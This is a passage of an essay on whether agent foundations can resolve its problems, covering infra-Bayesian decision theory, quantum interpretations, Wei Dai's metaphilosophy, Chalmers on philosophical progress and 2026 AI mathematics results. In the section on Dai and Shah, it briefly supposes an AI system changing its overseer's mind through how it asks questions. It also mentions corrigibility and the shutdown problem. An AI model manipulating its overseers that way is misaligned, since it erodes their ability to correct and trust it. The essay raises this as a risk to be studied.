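In the updateless version, an agent chooses a whole plan in advance and keeps to it whatever it later learns. This version does well in all three cases, but Kosoy said nobody had given it a full mathematical definition before her own work. It is hard to define because of the same problem with untaken actions that led Demski and Garrabrant's program to take five dollars instead of ten.

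The dispute is also narrower than the surveys suggest, because people disagree only about how to act when they have made no commitment. A causal reasoner who could sign a binding contract before the predictor made its forecast would commit to taking a single box. Kosoy made the same point about the coin toss, where the older theories favour committing in advance but provide no way to do so within the theories themselves.

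### How infra-Bayesianism handles the boxes

Kosoy thinks these puzzles arise from a gap in our understanding. In her view, people are confused about quantum mechanics because they lack an exact theory of what exists and how an agent can know about it, and alignment needs the same theory. If she is right, a good theory of agency should resolve both puzzles, so researchers can use them as tests, which would give agent foundations something like the question Hilbert gave Turing.

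Her candidate begins with infra-Bayesianism, the framework she developed with Alex Appel for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. A predictor creates this situation. If Alice simulates Bob while he is simulating her, the simulation never ends. So an agent limited to hypotheses simple enough for it to work with can't exactly model something that is modelling it.

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must assign a probability to everything. Suppose an agent sees an endless string of ones and zeros in which every second digit is zero and the others follow a rule too complicated for it to learn. A Bayesian agent must guess about the complicated digits too, and Kosoy points out that bad guesses there can prevent it from learning the simple pattern. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions, such as all those in which every second digit is zero,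 with no restriction on the rest. The agent judges each action by its expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set, and chooses the action that does best. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent can expect to do at least that well.

Simple pessimism gives what a one-boxer considers the wrong result in Newcomb's problem. The worst case for taking A alone is nothing, and the worst case for taking both is $1,000, so a pessimist takes both. Kosoy and Appel avoid this with a device they call Nirvana. If the agent does something other than what the predictor forecast, the agent gets an infinite reward under the hypothesis. The adversary minimizes the agent's reward, so it never chooses a case in which the forecast is wrong.

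| | Forecast: A alone | Forecast: both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A alone | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent now takes A alone. In a later AXRP episode, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy described the resulting behaviour as more or less equivalent to functional decision theory. She claims the agent succeeds on a very large class of such problems, though perhaps not all.

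A two-boxer can object that the infinite rewards assume the point in dispute, because they make the agent reason as if the contents of A followed from its choice. Two-boxers say that a choice made now can't have that effect. Kosoy could reply that an agent playing many rounds would find A full whenever it took A alone, and would learn to rely on this. But two-boxers already accept that the forecasts are accurate, so that discovery wouldn't change their minds. Kosoy and Appel do show that an agent can follow the one-boxer's policy without modeling its predictor in full, which is useful for building an agent, whoever is right about rationality.

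Newcomb's problem is a poor test of a theory because a test needs an answer that people accept beforehand, and most decision theorists would reject the answer used here.

### Quantum mechanics as a test

Quantum mechanics is better in this respect, because everyone accepts the Born rule's probabilities. But Kosoy complains that the existing interpretations don't give an agent enough information. Copenhagen provides probabilities for observations, which is enough for an agent that cares only about what it observes, but not for someone who wants fewer people to catch malaria, including people they will never meet. Many-worlds describes a whole universe that an agent could care about, but she thinks it lacks a proper rule for what an observer should expect to see.

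She and Appel extended infra-Bayesianism to cover such cases, calling the result infra-Bayesian physicalism. On AXRP she illustrated the need for it with an example in which someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera and every pixel goes black. An agent like AIXI, which frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, might seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black, since "all pixels black" is a very short description. A physicist would dismiss the idea at once, because one camera and one towel have no special role in physics.

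A physicalist agent instead starts with a description of the universe from outside and searches it for places where its own program is running. The agent should expect to see the inputs that the program receives there. On this view, the universe consists of information about computations. If somebody has worked out the 700th digit of pi, for example, the universe contains that fact.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies infra-Bayesian physicalism to a toy model. The agent is a fixed set of rules with a memory tape, and it makes a limited number of observations of a quantum system. The wavefunction never collapses, and the Born rule gives the probabilities of the results for each possible measurement. The model leaves the joint probabilities of results from different measurements unspecified, since quantum mechanics doesn't define them when two measurements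 can't both be made. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then turns this partial description into a set of beliefs about which copies of the agent exist and what each has seen.

These beliefs need not match Copenhagen exactly. The paper shows by counterexample that there can be more or fewer copies of the agent than one, and that the probabilities can differ. Several copies can exist with different memories, so this is a form of many-worlds, but some branches may contain no copy. The paper does prove a looser agreement. If the Born rule makes some set of observations very unlikely, the framework allows a probability close to one that no copy of the agent makes them. If the Born rule makes them very likely, the probability that no copy makes them has to be close to zero. Over a long series of experiments, every copy would find that its records fit the usual statistics.

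Kosoy called this a milestone and said she had not been sure beforehand that it would work, so this was a real test. It was easier than it sounds, though, because the Born rule is one of the assumptions. The uncertain step was going from separate measurements to what an agent experiences. Another reason for caution is that in the original framework, an agent can never prefer that a computation not run, so it can't regard a painful experience as worse than none. Kosoy wants to recheck the result in a version without that restriction.

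One reader also asked how probability distributions could reproduce interference. Kosoy answered that Bell's theorem excludes only local theories with ordinary probabilities and one world, whereas hers uses sets of distributions and several worlds. She did not know whether her interpretation was local. Another reader thought the project was circular, because knowing what exists requires the right interpretation of physics, finding that interpretation requires a theory of knowledge, and a theory of knowledge depends on what exists. The same reader doubted that information could be all there is, since reading a wine label is different from drinking the wine.

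The circularity isn't necessarily a serious problem, because scientists often improve their instruments and theories together. The wine case is harder for Kosoy. She hoped an exact theory would end the confusion, but this reader objected to one of its premises, and no theorem derived from that premise could answer the objection. Critics of the Copenhagen interpretation are in much the same position, since they accept all of its predictions.

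### Wigner's friend without quantum mechanics

The two interpretations differ most clearly in a thought experiment that the physicist Eugene Wigner published in 1961. Wigner's friend measures a particle in a sealed laboratory and sees a definite result. Wigner, outside, treats the whole laboratory as a quantum system, so for him the friend is in a superposition of having seen each result. With fine enough control, he could in principle make the laboratory interfere with itself, which should be impossible if the wavefunction collapsed when the friend looked.

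Kosoy argues that the Copenhagen interpretation gives Wigner and his friend contradictory beliefs, and that her framework doesn't. She and her colleagues checked this case but have not fully formalised the general claim. The reader who thought her project circular replied that Wigner and his friend disagree only about when the collapse happened, and never record conflicting results. The reader concluded that this disagreement isn't a problem for someone who uses Copenhagen only to predict observations.

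Jones and Mueller (2026), in *On the significance of Wigner’s Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, argue that the main features of this puzzle appear whenever somebody can duplicate an observer, although physicists usually treat it as peculiar to quantum theory. Suppose a machine scans you and builds two copies, one in a red room and one in a blue room. What probability should you give beforehand to seeing red? A complete physical description of the machine doesn't settle it, because one copy will see red and the other will see blue. Each copy can see the colour of its own room, but people outside will find both rooms occupied whatever you predicted, so they can't check your answer.

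Jones and Mueller call the common element "Restriction A", which means that a physical theory cannot always give one set of joint probabilities for what every agent will observe. They find the same difficulty in cosmology, where some theories imply that random fluctuations will produce vast numbers of brains with false memories, and an observer has to ask how likely they are to be such a brain. They also draw a comparison with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with a drug that makes her forget the first waking. Each time she wakes, she has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Half of the experiments involve heads, but only a third of the wakings do. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 28 per cent said one third, 19 per cent said one half and 54 per cent gave some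 other answer.

This supports part of Kosoy's position. If the puzzle survives without quantum theory, its source may lie in how agents should reason about copies of themselves, which is a question for agent foundations. It is also a practical question for software, which people can copy far more easily than they can put a laboratory into a superposition. But the puzzle's survival doesn't suggest that the answer is near. Physicists can hope that an experiment will eventually favour one interpretation, and 58 per cent of those in the *Nature* survey believed experiments would help. In 2025 one group argued that particles tunnelling through barriers moved at speeds that didn't fit Bohm's theory. No such experiment could settle whether Beauty should answer one half or one third, since both camps expect the same wakings.

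### Can a designer just calculate?

Physicists built lasers and computer chips without settling what the wavefunction is. The physicist David Mermin called this attitude "shut up and calculate". Renato Renner, who works on the foundations of quantum mechanics, told *Nature* that nobody would have a quantum computer "if everyone was like me", as Scientific American reports. Ignoring the question works because the interpretations of quantum mechanics lead to the same calculations.

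Rival decision theories recommend different actions in Newcomb's problem. A program that meets a good predictor has to take one box or two, so its designer can't avoid the choice by having no opinion. Programs are also more likely than people to meet such predictors, because others can read their code or run them in advance. In this respect Newcomb's problem is a better comparison for agent foundations than quantum mechanics, and its record is more discouraging.

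However, a designer may not need to know which decision rule is rational. Philosophers who disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem agree about what each rule recommends, so a designer could pick the rule whose behaviour people prefer. The designer would then mainly need to know that the system will keep following that rule, which is hard to establish. A causal reasoner that expected to deal with predictors would have a motive to bind itself in advance, and an AI system might do so by rewriting itself. Developers also don't write a decision rule into the neural networks they train, so they would first have to find out which rule, if any, a network had learned.

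In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy argues that designers can't leave any basic question about agency open. If an AI system lacks some aspect of agency that people don't understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AI. If the system has that aspect, the designers don't know how it works and have probably failed to align the system. The history of quantum mechanics is a reason to doubt this argument, because it shows that people can understand how something behaves well enough to use it while disagreeing about what it is. Physicists don't agree on why a measurement has one result, yet they can predict the statistics of measurements extremely well, and engineers rely on those predictions.

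Kosoy would judge a theory by whether it is rich, explains things, connects with other subjects and is useful in practice, not by whether it produces agreement. By that standard decoherence and Bell's theorem count as successes, and so could a theory of agency that left philosophers disagreeing about Newcomb's problem. But engineers could trust quantum mechanics because they had tested its predictions in the conditions where they meant to use it. Designers worried about systems more capable than any yet built can't test a theory of agency that way in advance, so they would have to rely more on its assumptions being right.

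## Is it closer to philosophy's oldest problems?

A theory of aligned agents may need to answer questions much older than Newcomb's problem, which dates back only about sixty years. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about what is worth wanting and what counts as a good reason. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has argued since the early days of AI safety research that such a theory may depend on these questions. He also contributed to the field by proposing updateless decision theory in 2009.

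Dai described how he came to this view in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023). At about twenty he thought that Bayesian probability, with weights like Solomonoff's, was an elegant solution to the philosophy of science. He then encountered puzzles about copying and forgetting, such as the Sleeping Beauty problem, which he and others could not fully solve. At twenty-five he turned to decision theory to find out where probabilities come from, and again made partial progress. By thirty-five he was asking how philosophers arrive at a decision theory. That question belongs to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works and what makes it good. Ten years later he wrote that he was not making much progress alone and that almost nobody had joined him.

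In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai compared philosophy to a kind of computer that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described. An ordinary Turing machine that solves a problem prints the answer and stops. Schmidhuber's machines may run forever and can change what they have already printed. Such a machine solves a problem if it eventually prints the right answer and never changes it again, but an observer can't tell whether it has reached that point. Philosophers are in a similar position, because a new argument can always overturn a conclusion they have held for years. Mathematicians can usually end a dispute with a proof.

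### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, applied this to AI. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right.
2. People find those questions very hard.
3. So AI will turn out well only if people answer the questions first, or arrange things so that somebody can answer them later.
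4. Every known way of doing either is likely to go wrong, because developers compete, coordination is difficult and people's own values are easy to corrupt.
5. A good outcome is therefore harder to reach than it would be if the problems were only technical.

He knew of five ways to satisfy the third step. People could solve the important problems and program in the answers. They could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in. They could have an AI learn philosophical reasoning from humans or simulations of them. They could halt technology after AI but before space colonisation, and think for thousands or millions of years. Or they could build corrigible systems, which accept correction from their users, and rely on enough users to care about philosophy and keep working on it.

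One commenter, Shmi, distrusted any list that claims to give the only ways something can happen. Dai replied that he had listed the ways he and others had come up with, and that every plausible approach looking difficult is some evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi agreed and gave an example from physics. By the 1960s physicists had successful quantum theories of electromagnetism and were making progress on the weak nuclear force. Gravity seemed to belong to the same reference class, yet half a century later physicists had made very little progress on it.

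Shmi's other example supports the opposite conclusion. In the 1950s Soviet physicists calculated that the quantum theory of light and electrons breaks down at enormous energies, and many gave up on theories of that type. Physicists elsewhere carried on, and the theory now predicts the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion, although nobody has repaired the flaw. Shmi suspected that alignment researchers could also make adequate progress without resolving every philosophical difficulty. But physicists know roughly at what energies their theory fails, and no experiment comes near them, whereas nobody knows at what point an unanswered question about values would start to matter.

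William_S, another commenter, questioned the first step, suggesting that people might answer philosophical questions well enough for a pretty good future, even if the best possible future required answers they would never find. Dai agreed that there was a significant chance of this but did not want to rely on it. William_S then concluded, about as strongly as the argument allows, that it gives a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because a great deal of value is at stake, but does not prove that other work is doomed without it.

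### Which questions have to come first?

Rohin Shah argued in reply to Dai that if people build a corrigible system, they and the system can work on the philosophical questions afterwards, so it is useful to find out which questions they must settle beforehand. Many of Dai's worries, such as people not knowing how to be cautious, already apply without AI.

Dai objected that people's values might not survive the wait. A system that keeps asking its overseer difficult questions could change the overseer's mind by how it asks them. Companies would compete to give users what they want, including users who take risks, and control of the most powerful systems would tend to corrupt whoever had it. Shah answered that overseers who knew the questions could be dangerous could tell the system to hold them back until somebody had worked out which ones were safe. He admitted that he had no good arguments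 for his optimism and took it out of the newsletter item he was drafting.

Dai has since become more worried about the overseers. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) says that humans "can't safely serve as builders, overseers, or alignment targets for powerful AIs", and that more time to think would not be enough to fix this.

Shah's point about order still greatly reduces the number of questions that researchers must answer first. Nobody needs a complete theory of ethics to build a system that waits for instructions. But his plan depends on corrigibility, which is related to the shutdown problem that MIRI could not solve. Dai considers corrigibility a philosophical problem too, along with decision theory and logical uncertainty in MIRI's approach. If he is right about all three, philosophy's track record applies to questions that researchers can't postpone.

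### How much do philosophers agree?

David Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) is the best-known attempt to measure that record. Chalmers takes it as obvious that philosophy has made some progress, and asks whether philosophers have converged on true answers to their big questions as much as mathematicians and natural scientists have. He counts the questions that people considered big at the start of a period, because counting today's big questions would make any field look bad. People tend to call a question big while they still disagree about it.

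Chalmers suggests measuring agreement with a formula from statistics, 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is how often two people disagree and *D*ₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. On a yes-or-no question, two people answering at random would disagree half the time. If 60 per cent say yes, two people picked at random disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the score is 1 − 0.48/0.5 = 0.04, which is hardly better than chance. If 80 per cent say yes, the score is 0.36, and if everyone does, it is 1.

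In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, philosophers at 99 leading departments answered thirty questions. Only one view, that the external world exists and we can know about it, had more than 80 per cent support. On 23 of the questions, the most popular answer had less than 60 per cent. Those 23 included the questions closest to alignment. Asked what makes an action right, 26 per cent favoured duties, 24 per cent consequences and 18 per cent the virtues, and the rest gave some other answer. Asked whether there are moral facts, 56 per cent said yes and 28 per cent said no.

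One survey can't show how opinion has changed, and there is no 1809 survey of philosophers to compare it with, so Chalmers compares two old lists of problems instead. David Hilbert set mathematicians 23 problems in 1900, and by the time Chalmers wrote they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* came out in 1912, and none of its problems has an answer that everyone accepts. Russell wrote in his preface that he had mostly kept to problems on which he thought he could say something positive, so he doesn't seem to have chosen ones he considered hopeless.

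Chalmers explains this by arguing that philosophers seldom have premises that their opponents must accept. A mathematician who rejects a proof has to find a mistake in it or give up an axiom, whereas a philosopher can usually deny one premise, accept a slightly odd consequence and keep the original view in a more sophisticated form. Philosophers do agree on many negative results. Suppose you look at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. You have a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but most people would say that you don't know the time, so knowledge can't simply be justified true belief. Almost all philosophers accept this conclusion, but they still don't agree on what knowledge is. Agent foundations has some similar negative results, such as the proofs that AIXI fails when it is part of its own world.

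### Replies to Chalmers

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar argued in a 2017 book that pessimists mistake new questions for old ones. Descartes, for example, asked how a mind could arise from matter that only takes up space and pushes other matter around. Matter turned out not to be like that, so nobody needs to answer his question any more. Philosophers now ask how a mind could arise from matter as physicists describe it, and since they still call this the mind-body problem, it looks as though they have been stuck since 1641. Stoljar is right that this hides some progress, but people who need an answer they can use are not much better off if a new version of the problem keeps replacing the old one.

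Philosophy Now's *The P Word* asks whether philosophy should progress in the way that science does. Nobody minds that modern playwrights haven't surpassed Shakespeare, but a scientist who hadn't got beyond Galileo would not be taken seriously. This may reassure philosophers, but not people who want to build something with a theory of agency.

*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) considers a cause that might be easier to remove. Philosophers divide big questions into smaller ones, as scientists do, and could in principle combine the results. But they are very reluctant to take one another's findings for granted, and some consider it unphilosophical to do so. Agent foundations has an advantage here. Patrick LaVictoire and his colleagues could use Löb's theorem to build cooperating programs without first debating whether Löb was right.

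### Solved questions stop being philosophy

Russell's book also contains the standard defence of philosophy's record. He wrote that once people can have definite knowledge of a subject, they stop calling it philosophy and it becomes a separate science, which leaves philosophy with the questions nobody can yet answer. The studies of the heavens and of the human mind were both once part of philosophy. Probability and causality similarly moved into mathematics. Someone who judges philosophy by its remaining questions therefore overlooks its successes.

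An invented example shows how much this helps the optimist. Suppose philosophers had 100 open questions in 1800. In one version, all are equally hard, and people settle 15 per cent of those remaining every fifty years. In the other, half are easy and half are so hard that nobody ever settles them.

| | Equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Settled every 50 years | 15% of those still open | Half of the easy ones, none of the hard ones |
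| Settled by 2000 | 48 | 47 |
| Still open in 2000 | 52 | 53 |
| Chance that an open question is settled by 2050 | 15% | 3% |

In both versions, a visitor in 2000 who looks only at philosophy departments sees a success rate of zero, when the true rate is nearly half. Correcting this improves the outlook for a new question. But the outlook for a question that has been open since 1800 depends on which version is true, because if the questions differ in difficulty, nearly all of those still open are hard.

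Chalmers thinks the questions that found answers differ from those that didn't, because it is implausible that luck alone separated them. He also points out that the new sciences often left the original question unanswered. Psychologists have learned a great deal without explaining how mind and body are related, and linguists have not settled the deepest questions about meaning. Economics grew partly out of moral philosophy, but economists study how people pursue what they want and leave the question of what is worth wanting to philosophers.

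Russell did not think his defence covered every question. He thought some would probably stay insoluble unless human intellect became quite different, including whether good and evil matter to the universe or only to people. Ethics is one of philosophy's oldest problems, and philosophers have converged on parts of it. They now agree that all people are in some sense equal, which many of their predecessors denied. Chalmers suggests that this agreement reflects a broader change in society rather than a new method that people could apply to other moral questions.

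Most of Emmy's problems are newer. People have discussed choice under uncertainty since Pascal, but hardly anyone before the twentieth century asked how a program should reason about a world that contains its own source code. A few decades without an answer is too short a time to show that a question is one of the hard ones. Few people have worked on these questions either. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai suggested that metaphilosophy might have easy discoveries left because so few people had seriously looked. His own slow progress over the next thirteen years counts against this, but only weakly, because he is one person.

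### When is a subject ready to leave?

Thane Ruthenis argues in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning essay published by AI Impacts, that a subject leaves philosophy when somebody finds a suitable set of concepts for it. The set has to be much simpler than a full description of the subject, allow fairly accurate predictions, and work for nearly every case. Chemists have such a set in atoms, molecules and reactions. A concept that needs a new special assumption for each case is not ready to found a science. Phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release, had this problem. It fitted the fact that wood gets lighter when it burns, but metals get heavier, so some chemists gave phlogiston a negative weight in metals.

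Ruthenis makes this more exact with an idea from John Wentworth. Picture a spinning gear divided into thousands of small patches. If you know how one patch is moving, you can predict the movement of the others. But once you know the gear's speed of rotation, the first patch tells you almost nothing more about the rest. In symbols, if *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on describe the patches and *H* describes the gear as a whole, then

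P(*L*₁ | *H*, all the other patches) ≈ P(*L*₁ | *H*),

and the same holds for every other patch. A good concept is an *H* that does this for the whole subject. Ruthenis thinks that if experts still disagree about the right *H*, nobody has found it yet.

By this standard, agent foundations is still philosophy. Ruthenis uses it as an example of a subject that lacks its basic concepts, since researchers disagree about whether to define agents by ideal behaviour or internal structure, and about what it means for a realistic agent to have values. He also assumes there is an *H* to find. Chemists found a simple explanation for burning, but their success doesn't show that "agent" or "value" has one.

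### Aaronson's replacement questions

Researchers can make progress on a philosophical problem before the whole subject becomes a science. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Scott Aaronson on Philosophical Progress*, the computer scientist argued that when people have made definite progress on an ancient riddle, they have nearly always done it by replacing the riddle with a scientific or mathematical question that captures part of what they wanted to know, and answering that. A good replacement question must be precise enough that people can see what would count as progress, and its answer must be hard to ignore in later discussions of the riddle.

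One of his examples is the riddle of why anyone should expect a simple explanation of the past to predict the future. Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning replaces it with the question of how many examples you need before you can trust a rule that fits them all.

- There are about a million rules that take 20 bits to write down.
- A rule that is wrong at least a tenth of the time has a chance of at most 0.9²⁰⁰ of fitting 200 examples by luck, or about 7 in 10 billion.
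- So the chance that any bad rule among the million fits all 200 is less than one in a thousand.
- There are about 10³⁰ rules that take 100 bits, and to be equally confident about one of those you would need more than 700 examples.

Simple rules deserve more trust because there are fewer of them, so a bad one is less likely to fit the examples by accident. The proof assumes that future cases come from the same source. A sceptic can ask what justifies that assumption, a question much like the one David Hume asked in the eighteenth century. Aaronson grants this, but counts the argument's more sophisticated starting point as progress.

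Another of his examples concerns what it means to know something. In 2013 the largest known prime number was 2⁵⁷⁸⁸⁵¹⁶¹ − 1. The puzzle is why you can't claim to know the next prime after it, since you could find it by testing one number after another. Aaronson instead asks whether there is a provably fast method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number's length. Testing one number after another has not been proven to meet that condition.

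Much of agent foundations already works like this. Logical induction replaces "what should you believe about an unproved theorem?" with "can a fast trader make unlimited profits from your prices?" The second question meets both of Aaronson's conditions, because it is precise and anyone who discusses the first question now has to take its answer into account.

Replacing a philosophical question with one that can be answered leaves out part of the original. In Aaronson's account that is harmless, since somebody can always ask a further question later, and people can use Valiant's theorem without having answered Hume's sceptic. But the developers of a very capable AI system may not get a later attempt, and if the part they left out is what makes the system dangerous, a correct theorem about the rest won't help them. Aaronson's strategy is a good way to make progress in agent foundations, but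 researchers can't use it to judge when they have made enough.

### Is there a correct method to find?

Dai hopes that people will eventually understand philosophy as well as they understand mathematics. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, would say that Dai exaggerates the difference between them. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) summarises Williamson's view that philosophy is a science, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. On this view, philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people and needs no special method. The essay nevertheless concludes that Dai is more likely to be right. A commenter who sided with Dai argued that logic and set theory give people a formal model of mathematics, and Solomonoff's theory gives them one of science. Both models are far from perfect, the commenter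 said, but nobody has anything like them for philosophy.

Connor Leahy had the opposite doubt. Replying to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he wrote that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and that people may be making things up from their background and surroundings. He contrasted this with computation, where there did turn out to be a right way to think. He also argued that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. He expected to clear up more of his confusion by building a company than by thinking in isolation.

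Dai agreed that there might be no correct method and wished more people would study that possibility. But he asked which philosophical questions anyone had clarified by building a company. Leahy said that building one had helped him with everything from practical decisions to his own values, and asked what people can learn without constant feedback from the world. Turing's definition of computability is one answer, though Turing could test it on Hilbert's question. Leahy's warning applies best where there is neither an experiment nor a problem like Hilbert's to test an idea on.

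Even if Leahy's doubt were correct, the subject would still matter. Another reader pointed out that if philosophy has no right answers, people can't leave it to a more intelligent system to discover them. They would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing anything over to it. Leahy called this a reasonable position, but thought the practical way to pursue it was to gain more time.

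### Which of the field's problems are philosophical?

Chalmers's explanation suggests a way to sort the agenda's problems. A problem looks mathematical to the extent that people who disagree about the answer would accept the same proof, and philosophical to the extent that they could each reject a premise and keep their own answers. All four main problems have parts of both kinds.

| Problem | Mathematical part | Philosophical part |
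|---|---|---|
| Trusting smarter successors | What a system can prove about another system's reasoning | How much trust is enough without a proof |
| Logical uncertainty | How fast an algorithm can be if no trader can exploit its probabilities | Which probabilities are reasonable today |
| Decision theory | What each rule recommends | Which rule is rational, and what would have happened otherwise |
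| Specifying values | What an observer can infer from behaviour, given certain assumptions | Which wishes are mistakes, and whose wishes count |

The problem of successors is the most mathematical. Suppose a system acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and is designing a successor that works the same way. Before building the successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this about its own logic could prove every statement, including false ones. The successor would therefore have to use a weaker logic, and each later generation a weaker one still. People can recognize this obstacle and check a proposed way around it without settling a philosophical dispute.

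Logical uncertainty looked more philosophical in 2014 than it does now. Dai still called it a philosophical problem in 2019, three years after logical induction, and he had some reason to, because the definition of logical induction leaves open what to believe on any particular day. But people can now work on much of the remaining problem by proving theorems.

Decision theory is harder to place because philosophers have already partly formalized the question of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In work published between 1968 and 1973, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed that "if I had taken the five, I would have been poorer" is true if I am poorer in the most similar possible world where I took the five. The logic is exact, but people still have to judge which world is most similar. A program can't make that judgement until somebody defines similarity, and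 two philosophers can define it differently without either making a mistake.

Specifying values is the most philosophical of the four, even if designers need to know only what people want, which is a question for psychologists, and not what is really good. Suppose Anna says she wants to lose weight and then eats a cake. She may want to lose weight and have a weak will, or she may want the cake and say otherwise to please her doctor. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that nobody can separate a person's goals from their mistakes by observing behaviour alone, even with a preference for simple explanations. An observer has to add an assumption about what counts as a mistake. The theorem answers a good replacement question in Aaronson's sense, but the answer raises the original riddle again, because Anna's friends could agree on everything she has done and still disagree about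 what she wants.

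## Does AI's success in mathematics change the comparison?

AI Impacts last updated its data in 2020, so the 117-year half-life it found for conjectures measures how fast people solve them without much help from AI. In 2026 AI systems began settling famous problems, either alone or with a mathematician.

One of these problems dates from 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He thought the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. In May an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, mathematicians have since built on this work, and one group has written a paper refuting a conjecture about sums and products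 of real numbers.

In August OpenAI published ten more results from an internal version of Astra, its next model. One answers a question that Eugène Ehrhart raised in 1964 about convex shapes (shapes without dents) drawn on a grid of dots. He asked how large such a shape can be if its centre of gravity is on a dot and there are no other dots inside it. On a flat grid the answer is 4.5 times the area of a grid square, and the model found the maximum for every number of dimensions. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in computing at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model. The model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. As noze points out, someone checking the translation into Lean needs to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

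In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is about how much work it takes to tell whether *n* on-off switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its given position. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. Better methods multiply the work by about 1.3 per switch, and the hypothesis was that no method could bring this factor arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's method brings it that close for large enough puzzles.

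A computer checked that proof in Lean, and OpenAI asked the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead a review by outside experts. Xu (2026) reports in *OpenAI Uses AI to Refute a Foundational Hypothesis of Computer Science* that he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read, so the team rewrote it before publication. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

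The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and it is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude.

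The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how people checked the proof within a day. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Programmers had already proved that two of these checkers cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

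### How much faster is this?

Companies publicise their successes, and OpenAI had failed at other major problems before its August announcement. A list drawn up in advance, such as the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, gives a better estimate of the success rate. People had solved one by the start of 2026. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that an OpenAI model solved a second in September by showing that the equations for moving fluids can break down. The Riemann hypothesis was the third to be solved. If each of the six problems unsolved at the start of 2026 had a half-life of 117 years, the chance of solving two or more in one year would have been about 1 in 2,000.

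*About FrontierMath* describes another such list. The research organisation Epoch AI collects unsolved problems partly to provide a "denominator" for AI's successes, and had 50 by the end of July.

Experts who looked at the details predicted no better than the historical record. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. In October, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a panel of forecasters with good records had put the chance of solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10 per cent.

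So a forecaster who applied the 117 years to a well-posed problem in agent foundations today would probably be far too pessimistic. Whether this helps with the rest of the field depends on what sort of work the AI systems did.

### Known techniques or new concepts?

Epoch AI wrote that, as of July 2026, even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had "consisted of applying known techniques". Epoch AI would consider it a significant step forward if an AI invented a new theory to solve a problem.

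The first FrontierMath open problem that AI solved fits this description. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, it was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it. *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* quotes Brian as saying he had already wondered whether the AI's approach might be possible. Epoch AI later dropped the problem from the list because it wasn't notable enough, so its solution is weak evidence either way.

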